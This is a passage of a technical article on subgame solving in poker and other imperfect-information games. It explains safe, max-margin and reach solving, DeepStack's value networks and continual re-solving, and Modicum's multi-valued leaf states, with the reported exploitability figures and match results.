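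The guarantee is only relative to the blueprint, and keeping it can force the program to repeat the blueprint's mistakes. Kubíček and colleagues give the example of a blueprint that always plays Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors. An opponent who has chosen Scissors loses a point to this blueprint, and the new strategy must not let them do any better. The program must therefore play Rock every time, even though Paper beats Rock.

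### Max-margin

Burch and colleagues designed resolving mainly to save memory. A program could store only the opponent's values at the start of each subgame and reconstruct a strategy when it needed one. The method does not require the reconstructed strategy to improve on the blueprint, because the blueprint is already a solution to the gadget game.

Max-margin solving, which Moravčík and colleagues introduced in 2016, maximises the improvement it guarantees against every hand. It does this by making the smallest margin as large as possible, where a hand's margin is the fixed payoff minus what the opponent can earn by entering with that hand. Resolving requires only that no margin is negative. The max-margin gadget game subtracts the fixed payoff from everything a hand can earn and lets the opponent choose which hand to hold.

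In Matching Pennies with the same poor blueprint, the max-margin strategy guesses heads 75% of the time and tails 25%. The opponent now loses 0.75 points with heads instead of breaking even, and loses 0.25 with tails instead of winning 0.5. Both margins are 0.75, and the program's exploitability falls from 1 point to 0.25.

### Reach solving

Resolving and max-margin both defend against hands that a sensible opponent would have folded earlier. A seven and a two of different suits, for example, is considered the worst starting hand in hold'em. The program can let an opponent holding it earn slightly more on the turn, as long as playing it that far is still a mistake. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) introduces reach solving, which takes advantage of this.

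They illustrate it with a game called Coin Toss. The opponent sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails, then sells it or plays on. Selling earns half a point with heads and loses half a point with tails. If the opponent plays on, the program guesses the side or forfeits. The opponent loses a point if the guess is right and wins a point otherwise.

The blueprint guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. An opponent who plays on with heads therefore gets an average payoff of 0, half a point less than from selling. Brown and Sandholm call this loss a gift. Reach solving adds the gift to the fixed payoff for heads, raising it from 0 to 0.5. This lets the program guess tails more often, which lowers the opponent's payoff from playing on with tails, when playing on makes sense.

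| Method | Guess heads | Guess tails | Forfeit | Most the opponent can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Max-margin | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.375 |
| Reach max-margin | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Optimal | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0 |

Unsafe solving always guesses heads because the blueprint opponent plays on more often with heads than with tails. The optimal strategy depends on the payoffs for selling, which are outside the subgame. If those payoffs were swapped between heads and tails, the program should guess heads 75% of the time.

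The program must not use the same gift twice. Suppose that after the opponent plays on, chance leads to one of two equally likely subgames. With a gift of half a point, the program can let the opponent earn an extra point with heads in one subgame or an extra half point in both. If it allowed an extra point in both, playing on with heads would become better than selling.

A gift may also shrink when the program improves its strategy elsewhere. Brown and Sandholm therefore measured gifts conservatively in their tests, comparing the opponent's action only with alternatives that end the game immediately, such as folding.

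### Estimates instead of best-response values

Safe solving had existed for three years before Libratus, but programs did not use it because it did worse than unsafe solving in matches. One reason is that a best response to a weak blueprint earns more than the opponent could earn against good play. When the solver uses those high values as fixed payoffs, the program gains little by improving its strategy.

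Libratus instead estimates what each hand would earn if both players played well. This gives up the guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm prove a different bound for max-margin solving. Let $\sigma^*$ be the least exploitable strategy that the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames. If every estimate is within $\Delta$ of what the hand would earn against $\sigma^*$, then

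$$\mathcal{E}(\text{new strategy})\le\mathcal{E}(\sigma^*)+2\Delta.$$

This holds because no hand earns more than $\Delta$ above its estimate against $\sigma^*$. Max-margin does at least as well in its worst case, so the same bound applies to it. The estimate may itself be up to $\Delta$ too high, so the total error is at most $2\Delta$.

A poor strategy can still give good estimates. Brown and Sandholm tested this on a no-limit version of flop hold'em. With perfect play, one player wins about 37 mbb/g from the other. The estimate from an abstraction with only 0.02% of the full game's size was 35 mbb/g, even though the abstraction's strategy for the losing side could lose as much as 112 mbb/g.

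The program can also allow for errors in the estimates. Suppose two of the opponent's hands have estimated values of 1 and 10. One strategy would reduce these values to 0.99 and 9.99, and another would change them to 1.01 and 0. Ordinary safe solving chooses the first because the second lets one hand gain 0.01. The second is probably better, since the estimates are unlikely to be that accurate. Brown and Sandholm therefore tried drawing each fixed payoff at random from a range around its estimate, so that a tiny gain for one hand no longer rules out a large improvement against another.

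### Measured exploitability

Brown and Sandholm compared the methods on flop hold'em and on turn hold'em, which ends one round later. Both games allowed only a few bet sizes, which made it possible to calculate exact best responses. The blueprints clustered hands in the last betting round, and subgame solving then used the exact cards. The table gives exploitability in mbb/g for the larger of two flop games and for the most detailed turn blueprint.

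| Method | Flop, 200 clusters | Flop, 2,000 clusters | Flop, 30,000 clusters | Turn, 20,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach max-margin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Resolving with estimates | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
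| Reach resolving with randomised estimates | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving cut exploitability by about 77% in three of the four cases, but made the best flop blueprint almost ten times more exploitable. The method in the last row reduced exploitability by 76% to 83% in all four cases. Using estimates made by far the largest difference, except with the best flop blueprint, where plain estimates did worse than ordinary resolving.

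Reach solving alone helped only slightly, partly because it divided each gift among 1,755 possible flops, and many of the resulting subgames did not need their share. When Brown and Sandholm gave every subgame the whole gift, exploitability in the turn game fell from 233.5 to 175.5 mbb/g, but this weakens the guarantee. In another test, multiplying the gifts by 100,000 made the result worse than max-margin without gifts.

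### Nested solving for unforeseen bets

Subgame solving also replaces bet translation. When the opponent makes a bet that the abstraction leaves out, the program adds the exact bet to the game and solves everything that can follow. It combines the result with the blueprint and repeats the process at the next bet outside the abstraction. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. In the earlier example of a bet four times the size of the pot, the program would work out which hands to call with, instead of treating the bet as pot-sized or all-in.

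The blueprint contains no values for the positions after an unforeseen bet, so the program sets the gadget game's fixed payoff for each of the opponent's possible hands to the value of that hand's best action within the abstraction. If the new strategy gives the opponent no more than this value with any hand, the opponent gains nothing by choosing an unusual bet size. The payoffs are again estimates, but Brown and Sandholm found that they are accurate as long as the abstraction includes a few near-optimal bets.

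They tested this in a version of flop hold'em without card abstraction. The opponent could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, but the program's abstraction left out the three-quarter bet. With Ganzfried and Sandholm's soft translation, the program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/g. Nested solving reduced it to 150 mbb/g with resolving, 122 with max-margin and 119 with reach max-margin.

A nested form of unsafe solving reached 148 mbb/g, but when the blueprint leaves out a bet, this method has to start from the decision before it, because the blueprint gives no probability of reaching the bet itself. Starting earlier makes the subgame larger. If the blueprint left out the first bet of the hand, the program would have to solve the whole game again.

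### Equally good solutions that play differently

A gadget game can have infinitely many equilibria. They all have the same value in the gadget game, but Kubíček and colleagues showed in January 2026 that they can differ greatly in exploitability once the program uses them in the full game.

In Matching Pennies with the poor blueprint, the opponent can stop and take 0 with heads or 0.5 with tails. Stopping is at least as good for the opponent as entering whether the player always guesses heads, guesses each side half the time or keeps the blueprint. All three are therefore equilibrium strategies in the resolving gadget, although the blueprint forfeits half the time. In the full game their exploitabilities are 0.5, 0 and 1 point, respectively.

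The dominated action remains in the strategy because the opponent never has to enter the subgame. If the opponent stops with every hand, the program's play there has no effect on the result. In the full game the opponent cannot stop, so the program may well have to use that part of its strategy.

Kubíček and colleagues therefore require the opponent to enter with every hand at least a tiny fraction of the time, and take the limit as that fraction goes to zero. They call the result a gadget game sequential equilibrium. In the example, it rules out forfeiting, because forfeiting now lowers the program's expected payoff. Game theorists have long used similar refinements, but most require small mistakes at every decision, which can make the computation numerically unstable. This one requires them only at the choice that the gadget adds.

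The refined equilibria are still equilibria of the gadget game, so the safety guarantee still holds. For every ordinary equilibrium, there is a refined one that does at least as well against each of the opponent's hands, so the restriction doesn't exclude any better equilibrium.

Computing them requires only small changes. For linear programming, Kubíček and colleagues add a small term to the objective. For CFR, they make the opponent choose each option in the gadget with at least a small probability.

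### Using the blueprint to choose between solutions

The result depends on the prior, which is Kubíček and colleagues' term for how often the opponent enters with each hand relative to the others. They recommend taking the prior from the blueprint, so that the opponent enters more often with hands that an opponent playing the blueprint would be more likely to hold. Unsafe solving uses the same information, but here it affects only the choice among strategies that are already safe.

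Suppose again that the blueprint opponent chooses heads 51% of the time. If the program's blueprint forfeits half the time, the safety conditions are loose, and the refined solution is to always guess heads. This lowers the program's exploitability from 1 point to 0.5. If the blueprint already guesses each side half the time, no other strategy meets the safety conditions, so the program keeps its optimal strategy. Unsafe solving would always guess heads in both cases.

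Kubíček and colleagues tested the method on five-card Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and a small version of liar's dice. For each game they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated 20 more at random. In Leduc hold'em they solved every subgame that starts after the public card appears, and in the other two games they solved every subgame that starts after a fixed number of moves. They then measured the exploitability of the combined strategy with no prior, with equal weights for all hands and with the blueprint prior.

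Adding a prior never increased exploitability and often reduced it, sometimes by more than half. The gains were larger with resolving than with max-margin. Unsafe solving did well when the blueprint was poor but got worse as the blueprint improved, as it had in Brown and Sandholm's flop game. Resolving with the blueprint prior did about as well as unsafe solving and kept the guarantee. CFR needed more iterations to converge to the refined solution, but stopping early was no worse than using no prior.

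### When resolving beats max-margin

Researchers had generally considered max-margin an improvement on resolving, since every max-margin solution is also a solution of the resolving gadget. When resolving did better in practice, they usually blamed inaccurate value estimates. Kubíček and colleagues showed that resolving can do better even with exact values.

Max-margin measures improvement from the blueprint's values, so its solution is biased when the blueprint does much worse against one hand than another. In Matching Pennies, the poor blueprint does half a point better against heads than against tails. Max-margin improves the result by 0.75 points against each, which preserves the difference and leaves the program guessing heads too often. The resolving gadget also allows the optimal strategy of guessing each side half the time, which max-margin rules out.

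Resolving still needs a good way to choose among its solutions. In the tests, max-margin was often less exploitable than resolving without a prior, but resolving with a prior was less exploitable in Leduc hold'em. Kubíček and colleagues also played the methods against each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice, where the programs searched only part of the remaining game. Max-margin did poorly in Goofspiel and unsafe solving did poorly in liar's dice, while resolving with the blueprint prior did well in both.

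## DeepStack: stopping the search early with learned values

Libratus played the first two betting rounds mostly from a blueprint, because solving from there to the end of the hand takes too long. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that needs no blueprint. Before each action, the program solves the next part of the game, usually to the end of the betting round, and uses a neural network to estimate the value of everything after that. Chess programs have long stopped their searches early in the same way, but hidden information changes what the estimate has to contain.

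### Why a position has no single value

A chess position has the same value however the players reached it. A program can therefore search a few moves ahead, stop at a depth limit, and use an estimate, called the leaf value, for each position there.

Brown and colleagues show why this fails in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, their version of the game in which the stakes double whenever someone plays Scissors. Player 1 moves first but keeps the move secret until player 2 has chosen. If player 2 plays the equilibrium mix of 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors, each of player 1's moves is worth zero on average. A program that searches one move deep and uses these equilibrium values therefore assigns zero to all three positions and rates every strategy for player 1 as equally good, including always playing Scissors.

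The zeros are correct only if player 2 keeps to the equilibrium mix. Player 2's best reply depends on how often player 1 chooses each move, so the leaf values have to depend on that too. In the table, CFR chooses player 1's strategy, and the leaf values come from player 2's best reply to player 1's current mix.

| Iteration | Player 1's mix (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Player 2's best reply | Leaf values (Rock, Paper, Scissors) |
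|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | Rock | 0, 1, −2 |
| 2 | 20%, 80%, 0% | Scissors | 2, −2, 0 |
| 3 | 87%, 13%, 0% | Paper | −1, 0, 2 |

The values change in every iteration, and each change pushes player 1 away from whatever player 2 is exploiting. Over many iterations, player 1's average strategy approaches the equilibrium mix.

### Public belief states

DeepStack's network estimates values for a public belief state, which is a public state together with the probability that each player holds each private hand. This defines a complete smaller game, in which chance deals the hands with those probabilities and the players continue from the current pot and shared cards. In poker, if two betting sequences lead to the same pot, cards and probabilities, the same strategy is optimal after both.

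The network returns a counterfactual value for each possible hand of each player, because CFR updates the strategy for each hand separately. These values depend on how likely each player is to hold each hand. For example, a player with the second-best possible hand can expect to win much less if the opponent often holds the best one.

In any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, a program can calculate suitable values at a public state using only the probabilities with which each player's own choices lead to each of their information sets there. It doesn't need to know the strategies at other public states. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*.

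They also proved that no smaller summary works in general, though a particular game may allow one. For any opening part of a game, and any two histories in the same public state, where the public state is as small as the rules allow, the game can be completed so that ruling out one history changes the value of the other.

### Values for moves that a player never makes

The leaf values must be correct even for hands or moves that never lead to that leaf under a player's current strategy. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Matching Pennies in which player 1 wins a point if the coins match, plus a tiny bonus if both show heads, and loses a point if they differ. Afterwards, player 1 can either do nothing or give player 2 another 1,000 points.

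Player 1 should never give the points away, but if they currently never choose tails, a payment after tails doesn't change the expected result, so a strategy that includes it can still be part of an equilibrium for the rest of the game. A value function could therefore be based on strategies in which player 1 makes the payment after any first move they currently never choose.

With this value function, CFR's average strategy for player 1 converges to always choosing heads, which loses a point every round. Both players start by choosing heads and tails equally often. The bonus then makes player 1 switch to always choosing heads, and player 2 switches to always choosing tails. Player 1 could now win by choosing tails, but the value function gives that outcome a value of −999, so player 1 keeps choosing heads.

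The value function should instead give what a player would earn if they reached the position and then played well. Running CFR on the rest of the game gives these values, because CFR learns good play even after moves that a player never makes, as long as the calculation keeps the two players' probabilities separate.

Even correct values may not be unique. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, if player 1 uses the equilibrium mix, all of player 2's replies are equally good. The leaf values could then be 0, 0 and 0 or, if player 2 always replies with Rock, 0, 1 and −2. A network trained on a mixture of such solutions tends to learn their average. Kovařík and colleagues could not prove that this average is always a valid set of values, but it caused no problems in their experiments.

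### Continual re-solving

DeepStack keeps only two lists between actions. One gives the probability that it would hold each private hand, given how it has played so far. The other gives the most that the opponent should be able to win with each possible hand against the new strategy.

Suppose, for example, that the program is player 1 in the cut-down version of Kuhn poker, and that it always bets the king and bets the jack a third of the time. After a bet, it has the king with probability 75% and the jack with probability 25%. The opponent's queen is worth −1 chip, because folding loses one chip and calling loses one on average. The program would need to store only these three numbers.

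In hold'em, DeepStack starts with every hand equally likely and an estimate of what each hand is worth to the opponent. When it has to act, it follows these steps:

1. Build a game tree from the current public state, with only a few bet sizes.
2. For each of the opponent's hands, use regret matching to choose between taking the stored value and playing on, as in the resolving gadget. These choices determine how likely the opponent is to have each hand in this iteration.
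3. Work down the tree, multiplying each player's hand probabilities by how often that player takes each action with each hand.
4. Where the hand ends, calculate the values from the payoffs. At the depth limit, give the network the pot, the shared cards and both players' hand probabilities, and use the values it returns.
5. Pass the values back up the tree and update the regrets and strategies.

DeepStack repeats steps 2 to 5 for 1,000 iterations, or 2,000 on the river. It averages the strategies from the later iterations and picks an action at random, using the average strategy's probabilities for the hand it holds. It then discards the strategy and updates the two lists.

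| Event | DeepStack's hand probabilities | Opponent's values |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack acts | Multiply each by how often it takes that action with that hand, then rescale | Use the values just calculated for that action |
| A shared card appears | Remove hands containing that card, then rescale | Use the values just calculated for that card |
| The opponent acts | No change | No change |

The last row allows DeepStack to handle any bet without translating it. As in Libratus's nested solving, the stored value for each of the opponent's hands is what that hand could earn with its best action. DeepStack therefore doesn't need to consider the bet in advance or track what the opponent's bets reveal about their cards.

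### Making the search small enough

Searching only four actions ahead reduces the problem from more than $10^{160}$ decision points at the start of the game to at most $10^{17}$. That is still far too many to solve during play, so DeepStack also limits the actions in its tree to folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. The tree then has about $10^7$ decision points, and a single consumer graphics card solves it in under five seconds.

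Moravčík and colleagues used 100 random river situations to test the effect of limiting the bet sizes. A tree with only pot-sized and all-in bets was a ninth the size of one with nine bet sizes. After the same number of iterations, its values had an absolute error of 25.5 mbb/g, compared with 18.1 for the larger tree.

How far DeepStack searches depends on the betting round. Before the flop and on the flop, it searches to the end of the round, and the network evaluates the positions after the next shared cards. On the turn, it searches to the end of the hand but groups similar hands on the river. On the river, it uses the exact cards and needs no network.

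The first round takes especially long to solve because there are 22,100 possible flops. For the first 980 of its 1,000 iterations, DeepStack uses a separate network that estimates the average value over all flops. It evaluates every flop only in the last 20, the ones that count towards the final strategy. It also saves the solutions, so it can act immediately when the same first-round betting comes up again.

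The hand probabilities change in every iteration, so the network must re-evaluate every leaf each time. This makes the method impractical with Monte Carlo CFR, which may change the strategy millions of times. Brown and colleagues' program, Modicum, avoids these repeated evaluations by letting the opponent choose among several strategies at the depth limit.

### The bound on exploitability

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the error in the leaf values is below $\varepsilon$ and each search uses $T$ iterations of CFR, then

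$$\mathcal{E}<k_1\varepsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. The error at a leaf is the sum of the errors for all the hands there, measured from the closest set of equilibrium values because there may be more than one.

The proof adds up the errors from successive searches. The first search contributes at most $k/\sqrt T$ from stopping CFR after $T$ iterations and $j\varepsilon$ from the inaccurate leaf values, where $k$ and $j$ are again constants. Each later search can add the same amount, plus up to $\varepsilon$ because the stored values for the opponent's hands are also estimates. Since $j$ is at least 1, the total after $d$ more searches is at most

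$$\frac{(d+1)k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)j\varepsilon.$$

After four more searches, for example, the bound is $5k/\sqrt T+9j\varepsilon$. The errors add up from one decision to the next but don't multiply.

The theorem does not cover DeepStack as it actually played, for several reasons:

- **Bet sizes.** The proof assumes that the search includes every legal action, but DeepStack considers only a few.
- **Stored values.** The proof requires the opponent's values to come from a best response. DeepStack uses what each hand earned while CFR was playing against itself. In tests on smaller games, this generally gave less exploitable strategies, but there is no proof that it is safe. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that the slightly lower self-play values offset the value that each inexact search gives away.
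- **Guesses about the opponent.** When DeepStack acts first in a new round, it speeds up the search by relying heavily on its previous estimate of the opponent's hands. If that estimate is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.
- **Network error.** The proof needs a limit on the error at every leaf, whereas Moravčík and colleagues measured only the average error on random situations.

They also did not calculate the constants for hold'em, so the theorem gives no figure in mbb/g for DeepStack's exploitability. It does show that better values and longer searches can bring exploitability as close to zero as desired.

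### Training the networks

The turn network learned from 10 million situations with random shared cards, pot sizes and hand probabilities. To find the correct values, Moravčík and colleagues solved each situation to the end of the hand with 1,000 iterations of CFR+, allowing only pot-sized and all-in bets. This took more than 175 core-years, roughly a quarter of the computation for Libratus's blueprint.

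The flop network was trained on another million situations. Solving these to the end of the hand would have taken much more computation, so the solver stopped at the turn and used the already trained turn network for its leaf values. Solving them this way took a total of half a year of graphics processor time, split across 20 processors.

The training situations had to include hand probabilities that sensible players would never produce, because CFR passes through many poor strategies before it converges. To generate them, Moravčík and colleagues sorted the hands by strength and split them into a weaker and a stronger half. They divided the total probability between the halves at random, then kept splitting each half the same way until every hand had a probability.

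Each network has seven hidden layers of 500 units. To keep the input manageable, DeepStack groups the hands into 1,000 clusters and gives the network the total probability of each cluster. The clustering affects only the leaf values, and it still uses its exact cards when choosing an action. A final step makes the two players' average values sum to zero by subtracting half of any excess from each player's values.

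The turn network's average error on new situations was 0.026 of the pot, and the flop network's was 0.034. These errors are measured with Huber loss, which gives less weight to large errors than squared error does. The flop network's error on its training data was only 0.008, and the large gap suggests that a million examples were too few.

### The match against professionals

In November and December 2016, a few weeks before Libratus's match, DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. Moravčík and colleagues asked each to play 3,000 hands and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the top three. Eleven players completed all 3,000.

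Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g in chips (95% confidence interval). The AIVAT estimate, which used DeepStack's own network as the value function, was 486 ± 40 mbb/g. AIVAT changed the results more for individual players. The highest-ranked player won 515 mbb/g in chips, but the AIVAT estimate had DeepStack ahead by 70 ± 119 mbb/g. On the AIVAT estimates, DeepStack was ahead of all 11 players who finished, and its lead was statistically significant against all but the highest-ranked player.

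The high overall win rate was partly due to weak opponents. Two of the players who finished lost more than 1,000 mbb/g, although folding every hand loses only 750. The 22 who did not finish lost about 740 on average, while the six best finishers lost 154. Few of the players had much at stake, and according to Brown and colleagues they were not specialists in the two-player game. DeepStack's result therefore doesn't show that it was stronger than Libratus, whose smaller winning margin came against specialists playing for much more money.

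### Local best response

Local best response, which won thousands of mbb/g from the best competition programs, could not beat DeepStack in any setting. It lost 428 mbb/g when it could only fold or call, and 383 when it could also make pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds. With 56 bet sizes on the turn, it lost 775.

Moravčík and colleagues added a test with 56 bet sizes on the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its networks, and local best response lost 602. Changing the bets that DeepStack itself could make had little effect.

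These results show that DeepStack lacks the large weaknesses of the earlier programs, but they put no upper limit on its exploitability.

### Matches against other programs

Brown and colleagues objected that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs, even though training it took more than a million core hours. They suggested that its approach might not be practical or efficient enough for games like poker.

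Moravčík and colleagues had already argued that such matches are a poor test of how close a program is to equilibrium. In limit hold'em, earlier researchers had found no clear relationship between exploitability and match results. But this doesn't show whether DeepStack would have won.

Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* with their own version of DeepStack. It lost to Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 competition, by 63 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The standard error was 40, so the loss could be due to chance. Their version was also not an exact copy. Moravčík and colleagues had not published how they grouped hands on the river, so it used a river network instead.

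They then built an improved program, Supremus, which beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g with a standard error of 44. Supremus considers more bet sizes and uses a network at the end of every round except the last. They trained its networks on 50 million river, 20 million turn and 5 million flop situations. The flop network's error on new situations was 0.011 of the pot, a third of DeepStack's. Supremus runs entirely on a graphics processor and completes 1,000 iterations on the flop in 0.8 seconds, more than six times as fast as DeepStack.

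Supremus uses a version of discounted CFR that leaves the first 100 iterations out of the average strategy. Updating the players in turn usually works better than updating both at the same time, but Zarick and colleagues found that the algorithm converged faster with simultaneous updates when a network supplied the leaf values.

Supremus used learned values for public belief states to beat a top precomputed strategy, although DeepStack itself may not have been strong enough to do so. Zarick and colleagues report that Supremus won 951 mbb/g against local best response in the setting with only folds and calls, more than twice as much as DeepStack, but this doesn't establish that Supremus is less exploitable than DeepStack.

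### Value networks in other games

Poker suits value networks because every action is public and the number of possible private hands barely changes. Kovařík and colleagues tested the approach on Leduc hold'em and on two games with secret moves, a five-card version of Goofspiel and a bidding game called oshi-zumo. In the last two, the hidden information is the players' earlier bids, and the number of possibilities varies between public states. The games have only 1,600 to 5,000 information sets, so the researchers could calculate exploitability exactly.

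They generated thousands of random strategies for the opening of each game, solved the rest with CFR+ and trained a simple network on the resulting values. They saved the network at different stages of training and used each version to solve the opening with depth-limited CFR+. When measuring an opening strategy's exploitability, they assumed that the same player would play the rest of the game as well as possible.

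In all three games, the method found strategies with low exploitability only when the network's values were close to optimal. With a good network, it did about as well as CFR-D, which solves the rest of the game in every iteration instead of estimating its value. The error measure used for training made surprisingly little difference.

The networks also estimated values well for public states that Kovařík and colleagues had left out of the training data, so random training situations were good enough in these small games. The later program ReBeL generates its training situations through self-play instead.

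## Modicum: letting the opponent choose a strategy at the depth limit

DeepStack's network must re-evaluate every leaf whenever the players' hand probabilities change, and generating its training data took a huge amount of computation. Brown and colleagues found a way to stop a search early that takes less computation. At the depth limit, they let the opponent choose a strategy for the rest of the game. Their poker program, Modicum, uses this method on a four-core processor.

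### Several values for each leaf

Suppose player 1 is searching and has a blueprint for the whole game. For each strategy on the opponent's list, each leaf gets a value equal to what player 1 would earn by following the blueprint from there while the opponent follows that strategy. Brown and colleagues call such leaves multi-valued states. The opponent's choice among the strategies is an ordinary action in the search, so CFR can find the right mix of them. The opponent must choose the same way at all histories they cannot tell apart.

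In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, where Scissors doubles the stakes, a one-move search with equilibrium values could not tell good strategies from bad ones. Giving player 2 one option for each reply produces these leaf values for player 1:

| Player 1's move | Player 2 picks Rock | Player 2 picks Paper | Player 2 picks Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

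Player 2 has not seen player 1's move, so they must pick one column for all three rows. If they could choose separately for each row, they would take the lowest number each time and always win. To break even against every column, player 1 has to play Paper at least twice as often as Scissors, Rock at most twice as often as Scissors, and Rock at least as often as Paper. Only the equilibrium mix of 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors meets all three conditions.

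The strategy the search chooses depends on which options are on the list. Without the Scissors column, it would settle on 80% Paper and 20% Scissors, which loses an average of 1.6 points a round to an opponent who plays Scissors.

### When the values are sufficient

Brown and colleagues proved that this approach can recover an equilibrium strategy in any two-player zero-sum game. The proof assumes that player 1 has followed an equilibrium strategy $\sigma_1^*$ up to the start of the subgame. Two sets of values are then enough to compute an equilibrium strategy inside it:

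- for each of the opponent's information sets at the start of the subgame, what a best response to $\sigma_1^*$ would earn
- for each leaf and each pure strategy of the opponent, what player 1 would earn by following $\sigma_1^*$ from there.

The first set supplies the fixed payoffs for a resolving gadget, and a search from the start of the game doesn't need it. With the second set, the opponent can build any strategy by mixing pure ones, so player 1 cannot do better in the worst case than $\sigma_1^*$. Any solution to the search must therefore do exactly as well as $\sigma_1^*$, which makes it part of an equilibrium too.

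In practice, a program has only a rough blueprint in place of $\sigma_1^*$, and it cannot list every pure strategy. Brown and colleagues argue that a short list can still cover many strategies, because the opponent chooses separately at each leaf information set. With ten options at each of 100 leaf information sets, the opponent has $10^{100}$ combinations. They all use the same ten strategies, however, so they leave out any reply that none of the ten contains.

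### Two ways to make the options

One way to create the opponent's strategies is to bias the blueprint. For example, a program can multiply the opponent's probability of folding by ten at every decision, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, this biased copy would still be a best response to the blueprint, because a player in equilibrium mixes only between equally good actions. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, three copies of the equilibrium strategy, each biased toward a different move by the same factor of ten, are enough to restore the right mix.

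The other way is to add best responses one at a time. The program starts with only the opponent's blueprint on the list and solves the depth-limited game. It then computes an approximate best response to the solution, adds it to the list and solves again. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the first search might return "always Rock", which adds Paper to the list. The next two might return "always Paper" and "always Scissors", which add Scissors and Rock. The fourth search has to return the equilibrium mix.

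Because a real blueprint has weaknesses, some of these best responses will beat it. The search then overestimates the opponent and plays too cautiously. Brown and colleagues suggest lowering the values of those responses until they earn no more against the blueprint than the opponent's own blueprint strategy does.

### Exploitability in flop hold'em

Brown and colleagues used no-limit flop hold'em to measure the effect of the number of strategies the opponent can choose from at the depth limit. One player opened with a bet of three quarters of the pot, but the blueprint included only bets of half the pot and the whole pot. The program searched to the end of the first round to find a response. For each leaf, it averaged the values from the two matching positions in the blueprint. After the flop, it solved the rest of the hand with safe subgame solving.

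With a single value per leaf, the search produced a more exploitable strategy than soft translation did. With more values, it did significantly better than translation. With 16, it was almost as good as a strategy computed with the three-quarter bet in the abstraction from the start. Searching to the end of the game would have been slightly better, but would have made the subgame about 10,000 times larger.

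### Matches in the full game

Modicum's blueprint for no-limit hold'em took 700 core hours and 16 GB of memory to compute, compared with about 2 million core hours for Baby Tartanian8. At the end of the first betting round, the program lets the opponent choose among ten strategies, a set Brown and colleagues built by adding best responses. At the end of the second, the choices are the blueprint and three copies of it, one biased towards folding, one towards calling and one towards raising. Modicum estimates the second-round values during play by simulating the rest of the hand a few times from each leaf. From the third round on, it solves to the end of the hand. A hand takes about 20 seconds on average.

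The table gives the results in mbb/g with 95% confidence intervals, after AIVAT.

| Version | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per leaf | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per leaf | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Against Baby Tartanian8, most of the improvement over the blueprint came from adding search. Assuming the matches were independent, the extra values added 16 ± 9 mbb/g against Baby Tartanian8 and 12 ± 17 mbb/g against Slumbot, so only the first gain is clearly more than luck. Brown and colleagues tried to avoid bets that the opponents would have to translate, so the wins probably don't come from the opponents translating bets poorly.

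Brown, Sandholm and Amos consider Modicum probably weaker than Libratus, which beat Baby Tartanian8 by a much larger margin. They expect Modicum to be far less exploitable than the two programs it beat, but they infer this from results in flop hold'em and did not measure it in the full game. The sufficiency proof does not cover Modicum's early play, because the program uses unsafe solving in the first two rounds.

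### Comparison with belief-based values

Multi-valued states take little compute because their values don't depend on the players' current hand probabilities. The program evaluates each leaf only once, however long the search runs, so it can use Monte Carlo CFR. The network that estimates these values can also be small. Brown and colleagues trained one with 34 inputs and four outputs, while a network for public belief states in hold'em needs more than 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. However, when their network replaced the simulated hands, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10 mbb/g, about as much as it did with one value per leaf.

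Training also takes less computation, because the values come from replies to one fixed strategy. Training a belief-based network requires equilibrium values for many different sets of hand probabilities, and Brown and colleagues estimate that computing an equilibrium in a large game takes about 1,000 times as long as computing a best response.

The main disadvantage of multi-valued states is that the blueprint must already be close to an equilibrium. Belief-based values don't need a blueprint, so they are better suited to a program that learns from scratch. They also don't take more computation to use as they become more accurate, whereas the computation needed to solve with multi-valued states grows in proportion to the number of options.

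Brown and colleagues' objection that DeepStack had never beaten a top program is weaker now that Supremus, which also uses belief-based networks, has beaten Slumbot. Modicum's remaining advantage is that it needs little computing power.

### Learning the options

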